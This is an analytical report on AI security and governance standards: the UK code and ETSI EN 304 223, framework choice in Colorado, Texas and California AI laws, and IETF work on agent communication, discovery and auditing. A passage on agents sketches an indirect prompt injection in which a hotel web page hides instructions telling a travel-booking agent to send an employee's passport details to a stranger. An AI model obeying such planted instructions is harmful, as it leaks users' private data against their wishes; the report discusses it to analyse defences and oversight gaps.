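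DSIT gave reasons for most of these changes. It removed fixed time periods to avoid being overly prescriptive. It cut back the provisions on adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, after respondents called them too detailed and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for such tests. It rewrote the principle that had contained the safeguards requirement because some respondents had misunderstood it and others found it burdensome. The UK government does not identify who asked for which changes, so it is impossible to tell how far AI developers drove the weaker wording.

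ETSI changed little by comparison. The first nine of the thirteen principles are almost word for word the same in the British code and in EN 304 223. The clearest change between the two ETSI versions is in the status of 21 outside documents, including ISO/IEC 27001 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 specification listed them as necessary for applying the text, while the European Standard lists them as optional reading. This formally reduces the requirements on users, but it was probably a correction, since one of the 21 was an Australian agency's introduction to AI, and it is hard to see how a company could conform to that.

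### How much an auditor could test

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the text of EN 304 223, groups its thirteen principles into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle has numbered provisions, most of which specify who has to act. "Developers" create or adapt a model or system, "system operators" run it within their organisation or for clients, and one company can be both.

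The standard has 72 provisions, of which 49 contain at least one requirement ("shall") and 23 contain only recommendations ("should"). The recommendations cluster in the three principles on human responsibility, testing and monitoring a system's behaviour. Only 4 of the 15 provisions in these principles contain a requirement, compared with 45 of 57 in the other ten. The standard is therefore stricter about inventories, access, suppliers and documents than about whether anyone can notice and correct what an AI system is doing.

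Some requirements are easy to check. Companies must "implement and publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy", and an auditor can look for it on their websites. Developers that supply model components to others "shall release cryptographic hashes" for those components. These short digital fingerprints reveal whether someone has altered a file, and a customer can verify them without the developer's help.

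Other provisions leave nearly everything to judgement. Where a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) could be confidential, the developer "shall put proportionate protections in place". A password might be proportionate for a small model but far too weak for one that a foreign intelligence service wants to steal, and the standard gives no scale for judging what is proportionate. System operators must apply controls to the risks they find, but may take account of cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". ISO/IEC 42001 gives the same latitude to a company that wants to accept a risk to other people. A companion specification, TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing systems against the standard, which may remove some of the vagueness.

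### AI agents and the limits of security

No provision mentions AI agents. The closest one covers any AI system that interacts with other systems or data sources. In effect, companies must assess the risks of the AI system's permissions and grant them "only as required for functionality". For example, an agent that books business travel could have access to an employee's calendar and a booking site, but not to the payroll.

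A hotel's web page could contain hidden instructions for the agent to send the employee's passport details to a stranger. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. The standard's introduction lists it as a risk, and several requirements are relevant to it. The company must design the system to withstand adversarial attacks, limit the agent's permissions, and log what the agent does. These requirements don't specify which injections the agent has to resist or how often it may fail.

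The standard offers less protection when the agent makes a mistake without being attacked, such as misreading a request for four rooms and booking forty that it can't cancel. It requires systems to withstand "AI system failure", which might cover the mistake, but it only recommends designing for human oversight. It does not require the agent to ask before spending money, identify itself to the hotel, or stop on command. The 2024 draft came a little closer, because its provision on permissions also called for fail-safes outside the AI system "if necessary", but DSIT dropped that wording.

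These gaps follow from the scope DSIT chose. The code covers attacks on AI systems, but not attacks carried out with AI or wider questions of safety. Many respondents asked for provisions on ethics, bias or safety. DSIT declined, saying that other parts of the department dealt with these issues, and pointed to the government's promise of binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. A hiring program that rejects older applicants or a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice could therefore meet every provision of EN 304 223. ETSI (2026) planned a further report on generative AI, covering deepfakes and misinformation, but a technical report would not add requirements to the standard.

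The code's focus on security also made it easier to spread, because weak security hurts the companies that install AI systems. The code does less for outsiders. EN 304 223 defines a group of "affected entities", people and technologies that may never interact with the system, but only one provision mentions them, and it recommends supporting them during and after a cyberattack.

### ETSI's place outside the AI Act request

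The Commission did not ask ETSI to write standards for the AI Act. ActuIA, a French publication on AI, reported that the Commission had earlier included all three European standards organisations in its plans but named only CEN and CENELEC in a draft request of 5 December 2022. The Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) records that the two bodies considered the work to be within their competence. This does not explain why the Commission left out ETSI, which had an AI security group from 2019 and, according to an old Commission plan for standards work, had proposed formal collaboration with JTC 21 from the beginning.

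One possible reason is the influence of foreign companies at ETSI, which also prompted the 2022 amendment on requested standards. If so, the amendment may have resolved that concern for other laws. In February 2025 the Commission asked all three organisations for standards under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products (*Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request*, 2025).

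ETSI's position under the AI Act does not appear to have changed. When CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced measures to speed up the AI standards that October, their joint committee was still responsible for the work under the original request and a later amendment. EN 304 223 therefore gives no presumption of conformity. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for the standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations.

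ETSI nevertheless promotes the standard as aligned with the AI Act and "positioned to support implementation" of the Act's cybersecurity provisions. It has also published an article-by-article comparison of the Act with its own work. Under the Act, a provider can use EN 304 223 only as part of its evidence of compliance, as it could an ISO certificate. Customers who read ETSI's publicity could easily assume that the standard has more legal weight.

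### Who has to follow it

European Standard status does impose one firm duty on national standards bodies. They had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its own a week later. The rule helps spread the baseline, but it applies to stricter national standards as well as weaker ones. A country that wanted tougher rules would have to write them as additions consistent with the European text or put them into law.

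Companies don't have to follow the standard unless a contract or law requires it, and the British code is also voluntary. In January 2026 the trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the government would soon update the code to match the standard. ETSI's announcements don't name any companies that conform to the standard or customers that require it.

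The standard could still spread through supply chains. A company that works with an outside provider must investigate that provider, and "should ensure that the provider is adhering to the present document". The second provision is a recommendation, so a buyer can skip it and still conform. Public purchasing may be a stronger route, because EU governments have to draw on European standards where these exist. Some respondents urged the British government to use its own purchasing in the same way, and DSIT replied only that it was working with colleagues on procurement.

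### Whether ETSI was the easy choice

There is a good deal of truth in the sceptical view that DSIT, like any sponsor, picked the venue where it expected least resistance. British officials had already led work at ETSI, they valued its speed, and their text passed through almost unchanged. DSIT's stated reasons do not rule out this motive, since a text acceptable to industry should meet few obstacles in a fast process that gives industry a key role. Another, more innocent explanation for why the text changed so little is that the consultation had already dealt with many objections.

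It is harder to argue that DSIT avoided a stricter standards body, because it does not seem to have passed over a finished, stricter text. Britain had access to ISO/IEC through its national body, but ISO/IEC usually works more slowly. CEN-CENELEC was writing a cybersecurity standard for the AI Act that could gain legal effect across the EU and might well be stricter. But that standard has to support a law that Britain no longer helps to make, and it was still unfinished in October 2026. In 2024 the UK government observed that standards bodies had so far paid limited attention to baseline security for AI.

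DSIT considered legislation, the stricter alternative, but put it aside, saying that it needed more evidence and that international agreement should come first. This decision probably reduced protection more than the choice of ETSI did, because a law could have bound companies that sell AI in Britain, which no standards body could have done by itself. The government's voluntary code for consumer products eventually led to a law, which suggests that the AI code could too, although that process took several years.

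Low resistance did no obvious harm in this case, because the sponsor wanted companies to do more about security than many were doing. When DSIT began its consultation, 47% of British organisations that used AI had no specific security practices for it. But ETSI did not restore the safeguards that DSIT had removed from its draft, and a sponsor with less interest in safety might meet just as little resistance.

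## American state laws that let companies choose a framework

Britain chose a standards body for its security code and made compliance voluntary. Three American states have written outside standards into their AI laws but let companies decide which ones to follow. Colorado and Texas offered a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it follows a recognised framework. California requires the largest AI developers to explain publicly how they use standards. A company that wants an easy framework under these laws can pick an existing one without having to persuade a standards committee.

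The most important framework here is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published in January 2023 as free, voluntary guidance. It describes results that an organisation should work towards in governing its use of AI and in mapping, measuring and managing the risks. It has no "shall" requirements and NIST does not certify companies against it, so it is awkward for a law to require compliance with it.

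### Colorado's defence

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies to use "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

Frameworks came into the Act in two places. An employer that used a hiring program, for instance, had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework, and of the employer's own size. A company could also cite frameworks in its defence if the attorney general sued. It had to show that it "discovers and cures a violation" through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with one of these:

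- NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 together;
- another recognised framework, if "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the Act's own requirements;
- any framework that the attorney general had designated.

The first option in the enacted text joins the two documents with "and", so it requires both. The legislature's official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes the defence as compliance with "a" recognised framework, which suggests that one is enough. The clause on risk management programmes joins the same two documents with "or", and a court might have had to decide whether legislators intended the difference between "and" and "or".

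The equivalence test was odd too, because it compared a framework with the Act rather than with the two named documents, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Among other things, the Act required companies to tell applicants that they were using AI, to offer an appeal against a rejection, and to report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days. General risk management frameworks are rarely that detailed, so a strict attorney general could have rejected most of them. The two named documents might have failed as well, but the defence exempted them.

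The company had to prove all this to the attorney general. It did not need a certificate, though an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would presumably have helped with that half of the first option. The defence offered limited protection. It did not apply to a lawsuit by a rejected applicant under ordinary discrimination law, and following a framework protected the company only if it also fixed the violation.

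### How Colorado dropped the frameworks

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 "with reservations". Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) recounts that he warned of a complex compliance regime and a patchwork of state laws. The Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators tried to rewrite it in a special session in 2025, but Government Technology reported that they changed only the effective date, to 30 June 2026.

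Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law in federal court, which temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027, but Attorney General Phillip Weiser had confirmed that the state would not enforce the old law that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the 2024 Act "never implemented", so no company can have relied on its defence in an enforcement case.

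Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not mention NIST, ISO or any other AI risk framework. It drops the earlier law's duty of reasonable care, risk management programme and impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. Someone who gets a bad result is entitled to an explanation within 30 days, and may correct wrong data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation.

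Supporters of the change thought the 2024 Act had driven business out of Colorado. Senate Minority Leader Lisa Frizell said it "actually ran some off" (CBS News, *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*, 2026). Even Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the 2024 Act, called it "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC objected that the replacement removes many safety and testing requirements (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

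EPIC's objection holds for a hiring program that shortlists fewer older people. The 2024 Act would have required most employers to check for that disparity every year. The new Act lets a rejected applicant ask for a review, but few applicants can tell from their own rejection that a program treats their age group worse. Discrimination law still applies, and the new Act divides liability between the developer and the employer according to fault. Even so, the repeal has hurt older applicants more than an employer's choice of a lenient framework would have. Letting companies choose a framework also didn't win the 2024 Act enough business support to save it.

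### Texas's safe harbour

Texas enacted its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in June 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Ferraro and Saber (2025) point out in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that the act bans only a few intentional harms but widens the state's powers to investigate. The act (Texas Legislature, *H.B. No. 149*) prohibits using AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and a worse result for one group does not by itself prove intent. The hiring program's age gap would therefore probably not break this law, so the program's owner would not need a safe harbour.

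The safe harbour covers a defendant that has broken the law if it discovers the violation through feedback, testing, following guidelines from state agencies, or "an internal review process". Only the last of these involves a framework. It applies if the company "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the main framework, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework.

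Lawyers have read this clause differently. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats the framework as a condition for using internal review. DLA Piper (2025) lists substantial compliance with a framework as a safe harbour in its own right. Both firms wrote before the law took effect, so neither could draw on a ruling. The first reading fits the grammar better, because the second leaves the words "an internal review process" without a function. If the first is right, the framework matters much less than summaries of the law imply, since a company that finds a problem by testing doesn't need one.

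More worryingly, this part of the Texas law mentions only discovering a violation, whereas Colorado's defence required a company to discover and cure it. Read literally, the Texas clause would protect a company that found a violation and did nothing about it. A court may well reject that reading, particularly because another section gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them. A company would also struggle to argue that it "discovered" a violation it committed deliberately, so the clause probably helps most where an employee or contractor misused a system without management's knowledge.

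Texas has no equivalence test, and the Act does not define what makes a framework "recognized". The attorney general and the defendant would have to argue about that in court, after the violation. The penalties can be significant for a smaller company: $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that cannot be cured, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one.

### California's duty to explain

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers much larger risks. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must each publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as their model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards,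 and industry-consensus best practices".

The law does not name any of these standards or set a minimum. A developer could arguably meet this duty by writing that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and decided against it. Describing standards does not protect a developer from liability.

The law requires a developer to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes a vague framework safer for the developer than a precise one. A company that promises outside testing of every new model before release breaks the law if it skips a test. Promising testing "where appropriate" would leave it much more discretion. A developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

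*SB 53*, an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, describes an earlier version of the bill that would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols. The final law has no such audits. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a later California Legislature analysis. The new maximum, $1 million, is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer that must publish a framework.

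Illinois has since required annual independent audits in its AI safety law, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). California chose a voluntary system in a law signed in September 2026 that takes effect in January 2027. The law sets up independent organisations to assess AI models under the direction of a state agency (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney).

SB 53 gives developers much less choice in how they report accidents. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The office may let them follow a federal rule instead, but only after finding that the rule's reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer must declare that it is using the federal rule, and breaking that rule then violates California law. The office must withdraw its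 approval if the federal rule no longer meets the standard.

| | Colorado's 2024 Act | Texas | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What following a framework gains | A defence, if the company also cures the violation | No liability for a violation found by internal review | No legal protection |
| Frameworks named | NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST's Generative AI Profile | None |
| Minimum for alternatives | "Substantially equivalent" to the Act, or designated by the attorney general | "Recognized" nationally or internationally | None, except for incident reports |
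| Who judges | The attorney general, and a court if the case goes on | A court | A court, which checks the developer against its own framework |
| Certificate needed | No | No | No |
| Status in December 2026 | Never enforced; replaced from January 2027 | In force | In force |

### Whether the choice changes how companies test

Before releasing the hiring program, the company would follow NIST's main framework by evaluating it for bias, writing down the results, and deciding whether to go ahead. ISO/IEC 42001 has similar steps, and under both the company sets its own tolerance for risk. NIST's Generative AI Profile has many more suggestions on testing, but NIST wrote them for systems that produce text, images and other content, so many are a poor fit for a program that ranks job applications.

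None of the three frameworks sets a maximum for the gap between older and younger applicants, so under any of them the company could carefully record the gap and still release the program. The choice mainly affects the paperwork and whether an outsider reviews it, because an ISO certificate involves an audit, unlike NIST's documents. In Colorado, the pressure to close the gap would have come from the Act itself, which required reasonable care and gave no defence to a company that left a violation unfixed.

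### Flexibility and the easiest option

There are good reasons to let companies choose a framework. A firm that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 for customers abroad gains little from redoing the work in NIST's vocabulary. Standards bodies and agencies can also update a framework faster than a legislature can amend a law. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to align its rules for the new law with companies' existing compliance work and to allow at least twelve more months (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

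The argument that a choice of frameworks helps small firms is weaker for the smallest ones. Colorado's 2024 Act already excused many employers with fewer than 50 staff from the risk management programme and the impact assessment, as long as they did not train the system on their own data. But a firm with 40 employees that wanted the Act's defence would have needed to follow both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or find an approved alternative. An exemption or a simpler duty helps such a firm more than a choice of frameworks does.

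When a law lets companies choose a framework without setting a minimum, the main danger is that they will settle on the one that requires the least, and that courts will come to treat it as normal practice. Texas is the most exposed, because an industry group's undemanding checklist could become "recognized" through wide use alone. Colorado's equivalence test would have guarded against this, but it referred to the "latest version" of NIST's framework, so NIST could have lowered the state's benchmark by revising the document, without any vote in Colorado.

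Whether companies would choose frameworks this way is untested in Colorado and hard to observe elsewhere. It is unclear whether the attorneys general of Texas and California have used these powers yet. A Texas company that cures its violation within 60 days of a notice avoids court, so disputes about frameworks may leave few public records. Colorado's attorney general must report annually on enforcement actions and cure periods from January 2028, but the reports will not cover framework defences because the state's law will have none by then.

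## Agent communication at the IETF in 2026

At the end of 2026, the IETF still had no finished standard for communication between AI agents, although companies were already using two protocols from outside it, MCP and A2A. IETF participants spent much of the year deciding which working group should write which part of a standard. Each group has a charter that defines its task and usually lists what it won't cover. A safety requirement will go unwritten if every group leaves it to someone else.

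### From side meetings to Vienna

A new subject tends to reach the IETF through a side meeting, which has no official standing. Interested people may then ask for a "birds of a feather" session, or BoF, to discuss whether the IETF should take up the subject and sometimes whether to form a working group. The steering group decides afterwards.

Several side meetings at the IETF's 2025 gatherings in Madrid and Montreal were about agents. Cullen Jennings of Cisco and Jonathan Rosenberg held one in Montreal that drew 125 people in person and about as many online. In the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), Jennings later gave the example of an agent that reserves a restaurant table through a booking company's agent. The user's agent has to present the user's credentials, which raises the question of how the user can limit what the other agent learns. If the reservation costs money, the user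 should confirm it. Jennings wondered whether a standard would cause "prompt fatigue", in which people who get too many confirmation requests stop reading them.

Soon there were so many side meetings, often at the same time as official sessions, that participants struggled to follow them all. *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)* (Farrel, 2026) proposed an official session to share information, which took place in Shenzhen in March 2026. The organisers ruled out choosing between competing proposals. Their tentative agenda listed seven efforts for six ten-minute slots. One of the efforts dealt with trust between agents from different organisations, and two dealt with the networks that would carry the agents' messages. In *AI Protocols*, Jennings, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) listed four topics for their own effort: calling services, sessions between agents, keeping a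 "human in the loop", and access tokens with limited powers.

Three proposals had their own sessions in Vienna that July. In *Agent Communication Protocols*, Krishnan (2026) requested the session on agentproto, the successor to Jennings and Rosenberg's effort, and named nine proponents, three of them from Huawei. In *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities*, Farrel (2026) requested the session on DAWN.

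| Proposal | Who brought it | What it would standardise | Purpose of the Vienna session |
|---|---|---|---|
| agentproto | Engineers from Cisco, Huawei, Nokia, Alibaba and China Mobile, among others | Sessions in which agents and tools work on a shared task, and a framework that fits existing protocols together | To consider forming a working group |
| DAWN | Adrian Farrel, with presenters from Huawei Canada and China Mobile | How a program finds an agent and learns how to contact it | To consider forming a working group |
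| DMSC | Aijun Wang | An architecture for secure collaboration among agents of different kinds | Discussion only |

Huawei and China Mobile took New IP to the ITU in 2019 without first submitting it to the IETF. This time their engineers brought their ideas for agent communication to the IETF and defended them in sessions that anyone could join.

### What agentproto proposed to build

The proponents used the example of a business trip to explain their session protocol. A traveller's agent asks one company's agent to book a flight and another's to book a hotel. The traveller then tells their own agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The cancellation has to reach the hotel's agent, perhaps through several other agents, and interrupt any transfer still in progress there without affecting the flight booking. According to the slides in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)*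 (2026), existing web protocols can't do this. HTTP treats each request separately and has no concept of a continuing task. WebSocket keeps a connection open but cannot shut down one part of the work while the rest continues.

A session protocol would let agents start, change, pause, resume and end a shared task. This mainly serves interoperability, but it also has some safety value because a cancellation that reliably arrives can limit the damage from a mistake.

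The second deliverable, the framework, had more safety content. It would describe how an agent gets an identity separate from its user's, gets permission for only particular operations, and asks the user to confirm an operation before carrying it out. It would also cover what evidence agents should provide of their operations. A third set of documents would collect use cases and identify gaps in existing protocols.

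In January, Raggett (2026) told a W3C mailing list that the draft charter included a protocol for collaboration between agents, probably starting from A2A. By July the proponents had instead placed their session protocol underneath MCP and A2A, for both to use. This made direct competition with the established protocols less likely, but it meant that the maintainers of MCP and A2A would have to want the new protocol. At the Vienna session, Santosh Pallagatti asked why those maintainers would rebuild on a new foundation when MCP and A2A already handled sessions and context at scale. Rosenberg thought MCP's difficulties with sessions were evidence that a new protocol was needed.

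### The shows of hands

The chairs asked eight questions at the end of the agentproto session on 23 July. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) give these results:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
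| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

These results were not binding, because the IETF confirms consensus on its mailing lists. The IETF's attendance list shows 368 attendees at the session, and no question drew more than 210 answers. The minutes are a draft that Orie Steele, one of the chairs, compiled with an AI tool from two note-takers' minutes, the chat and the slides.

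Of those who answered, 124 thought the scope was wrong, but only 51 opposed forming a group "with this charter". Many people apparently wanted the group and expected to fix its charter later. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, a proponent, warned that a scope can be correct without being complete.

People who wanted a smaller scope and people who wanted a larger one both had reason to answer no, so the 124 no answers do not measure support for more safety. Brian Trammell wanted a smaller scope, limited to the fewest new functions that agents need. Stephen Farrell also favoured a smaller scope and suggested waiting until others had a working example. Altanai Bisht wanted the group to take on a safety subject that the draft charter excluded.

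The answers on implementation are less encouraging, which matters because a safety requirement protects nobody until someone implements it. Only 110 people responded, and 42 of them said they were willing to implement. Some of the others may not build products, and one willing engineer at a large company can matter more than ten elsewhere.

### What the IETF did next

*IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026), a machine-written news article, reported in July that the IETF had already chartered the agentproto group. There had only been a show of hands, which can't create a working group. The IETF now lists the group, Agent Communication Protocols, among its active working groups, with the same chairs as in Vienna. The chairs were to reopen the scope on a mailing list after the July session, so the final charter may differ from the July draft.

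DAWN's charter changed between the Vienna session and its approval. At the session, Rosenberg called discovery across the whole internet unsolvable and asked for a scope limited to a single organisation or domain, according to IETF minutes. The steering group invited comments on a draft charter until 31 August, then approved a revised version. DAWN's full name also changed, from "Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities" to "Discovery of Agents With Names".

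The IETF's approved charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), dates from 22 October. It covers finding agents within a local network such as a shop's, within an organisation, and between organisations that already trust each other. It excludes searching the wider internet, so Rosenberg got part of what he wanted. The group must also protect the integrity of discovery information, so that an attacker can't redirect a customer's agent by altering a shop's listing in transit.

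The IETF's November meeting in San Francisco included a session on auditing agents. The session's agenda set aside time to discuss a possible charter and listed agentproto as related work. The July discussion had made the need for a group on auditing easier to see by exposing a gap in the plans for identity and permissions.

### Safety duties between working groups

The July draft for agentproto put "AI agent behavioral security" out of scope, giving the example of preventing a model from hallucinating, but it expressly allowed the group to reduce the effects of hallucinations by asking users for confirmation. The exclusion is less serious than it sounds because a protocol can still make an agent ask before it books forty hotel rooms, even though it can't make the model correctly read a request for four.

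Bisht accepted that the group couldn't solve deepfakes, but objected to excluding behaviour altogether, arguing that if the protocol carried signals for auditing, applications could use them to detect fake calls and synthetic media. The draft's mention of evidence for agents' operations may have allowed such signals, but the exclusion gave anyone opposed to them an argument for leaving them out.

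Authorisation, the rules on what an agent may do, went to the group that maintains OAuth, the standard that lets people give one program limited access to an account on another without sharing a password. Suresh Krishnan, a proponent from Cisco, expected that group to handle both what an agent may do and how to communicate the policy. This makes sense if OAuth suits agents, but Kathleen Moriarty wrote in the session's chat that it had been found not to fit, though she noted that people had proposed changes. Farrell was concerned that the authorisation information agents would pass along was very complicated, and that nobody had shown they could handle it safely.

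Identity went to another group, WIMSE, which works on how running programs prove what they are. Naveed Ihsanullah questioned this arrangement because sessions end and credentials expire, while the draft charter promised that people would be able to audit an agent's actions and revoke its access. An audit has little value unless it can identify who was responsible for the agent. Ihsanullah asked whether the planned gap analysis would include durable ownership, meaning a lasting link between an agent and whoever answers for it, or assume another group had covered it, but the minutes record no answer.

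Suppose a company's agent books those forty rooms by mistake and cannot cancel them. DAWN's protocol could have helped the agent find the hotel, and agentproto's session could have carried the booking. An OAuth token could show that the agent had permission to book, and a WIMSE credential could show which program was running. Three months later, when the hotel pursues the bill, the session is over and both credentials have expired. The company may have replaced the agent or changed suppliers. The hotel might still trace the agent through old logs, if someone kept them. A court might well hold the company liable, but the hotel would first have to prove whose agent it was.

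The table follows six duties through the July draft for agentproto and the October charter for DAWN.

| Duty | agentproto draft | DAWN charter | Where the rest goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user before a risky action | In scope | Out of scope | Any change to OAuth goes to the OAuth group |
| Limit what the agent may do | Describes how existing methods fit together | Out of scope | OAuth group |
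| Prove which agent is acting | Describes how existing methods fit together | Out of scope | WIMSE |
| Judge whether an agent deserves trust | Not listed | Out of scope | No group named |
| Keep a lasting link to the agent's owner | Not listed | Out of scope, as identity management | No group named |
| Stop the model from making mistakes | Out of scope | Out of scope | No group named |

The fifth duty can disappear even if nobody wants weak rules. The proponents of agentproto had good reason to leave identity to specialists. DAWN's participants wanted a task they could finish, and finding an agent is a different problem from knowing who owns it. WIMSE can do its job well by proving what is running at a given moment. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but the hotel still has no dependable way to identify the agent's owner.

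The IETF's structure makes such a gap hard to close. In their slides, the chairs list the other IETF groups alongside the Linux Foundation's work on MCP and A2A, and warn that "we cannot direct it". Under the draft charter, agentproto would raise any change it needed with the group responsible for the protocol, and that group would decide. If the OAuth group declined a change, the draft would not require agentproto to take the work back.

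The push for a smaller scope could make this worse. Farrell suggested dropping the framework, Arnaud Taddei opposed it, and Trammell wanted it only as a reference for terms. Their doubts were fair, since Eliot Lear recalled an earlier IETF framework that arguably nobody had ever deployed. But the proponents had put confirmation, permissions and evidence in the framework. A group that wrote only the session protocol might finish sooner but leave more safety duties unassigned. Lear also acknowledged that a framework can reveal what is missing. Ted Hardie proposed writing it first, rather than alongside the protocol.

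### A partial answer on ownership

The auditing session in San Francisco grew out of a proposal made in May, two months before Ihsanullah asked about ownership. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) describes records that would show who started an action, under which authority, and how the agent's permissions changed. Existing logs often hold some of this information, but there is no common way to connect logs from different companies' systems. The proponents included people from Ericsson and Microsoft.

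A record of who started the booking, and with whose authority, could be enough for the hotel to find the company. The record would still have to outlast the session and lead the hotel to someone who could pay. An expired credential alone would be of little use. The session protocol would also have to carry the information needed to connect one company's records with another's, so auditing could depend on choices that agentproto makes.

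Another gap arises when agents use services without OAuth. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on the proposal, thought it worked cleanly for systems with full OAuth support but also needed to cover older methods such as cookies and API keys. A small hotel's booking site may well use one of these. Sweeney suggested an evidence format that would work with or without OAuth.

Kühlewind and Birkholz revised *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026) in September, but it remained an individual draft that no IETF group had endorsed. The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* page had also listed a draft on binding agents to a "security principal", broadly the party whose identity a system checks. Engineers were therefore working on parts of the ownership problem, but no group had the clear task of making the parts fit together.

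### AIPREF: a preference without enforcement

Publishers face a similar division of work when AI companies collect their pages. An IETF group called AIPREF is developing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, such as a request not to train models on it. A publisher could attach the preference to a page through HTTP or put it in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically).

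Flanagan (2026) explains in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that the AIPREF group does not try to enforce the preference, check which crawler is visiting, or determine whether an AI company complied. A second IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on the problem of identifying crawlers, using cryptographic methods for automated visitors to prove who they are.

A newspaper that forbids training on its archive could use Web Bot Auth to admit crawlers from companies it trusts and turn away other declared crawlers, although a dishonest operator might still disguise its crawler as a human reader. Once an admitted crawler has copied an article, the newspaper could not use either standard to find out whether the company trained a model on it, and would need a contract, a law or a leak.

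AIPREF's participants had trouble even with the narrower task of agreeing on a vocabulary for preferences. Minutes from the IETF (2026) record that by March they had removed many contentious terms from the vocabulary, and that they made progress at special meetings but little between them. They might never have finished if they had also tried to settle enforcement. It also isn't clear that engineers should decide what happens to a company that ignores a publisher's wishes, because that is partly a question of copyright law.

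The gap in AIPREF is easier to see than the one in agentproto. A publisher who reads that the standard only states preferences knows to look elsewhere for protection. The agentproto draft offered the prospect of auditing and revoking agents, so a reader could easily assume somebody was already working on ownership. A regulator might later refer to either finished standard without noticing what its writers had left to others.

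### Less duplication, but not fewer gaps

Flanagan compared AI work at W3C and the IETF in October 2026, and her main finding was "less direct duplication than you might expect". This counts against the idea that standards bodies are competing to write the same rules. If the two bodies cover different subjects, a company cannot get a weaker text by choosing between them. But avoiding duplication does not fill gaps and can help create them, since a group that wants to avoid overlap may leave a duty for the other group to define.

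Flanagan's comparison also covers only two bodies, and she names several others working on AI, including ISO, the Linux Foundation and the ITU. Her finding of limited duplication seems weaker for agents. The draft charter of W3C's Semantic Agent Communication Community Group includes identity and delegation, which the IETF is also working on. Shortly before the IETF's November 2025 meeting in Montreal, members of another W3C group, on agent protocols, discussed how agents could establish trust and prepared for the meeting, according to Chang (2025). People who attend both bodies can spot conflicts early, which may be one reason Flanagan found limited duplication.

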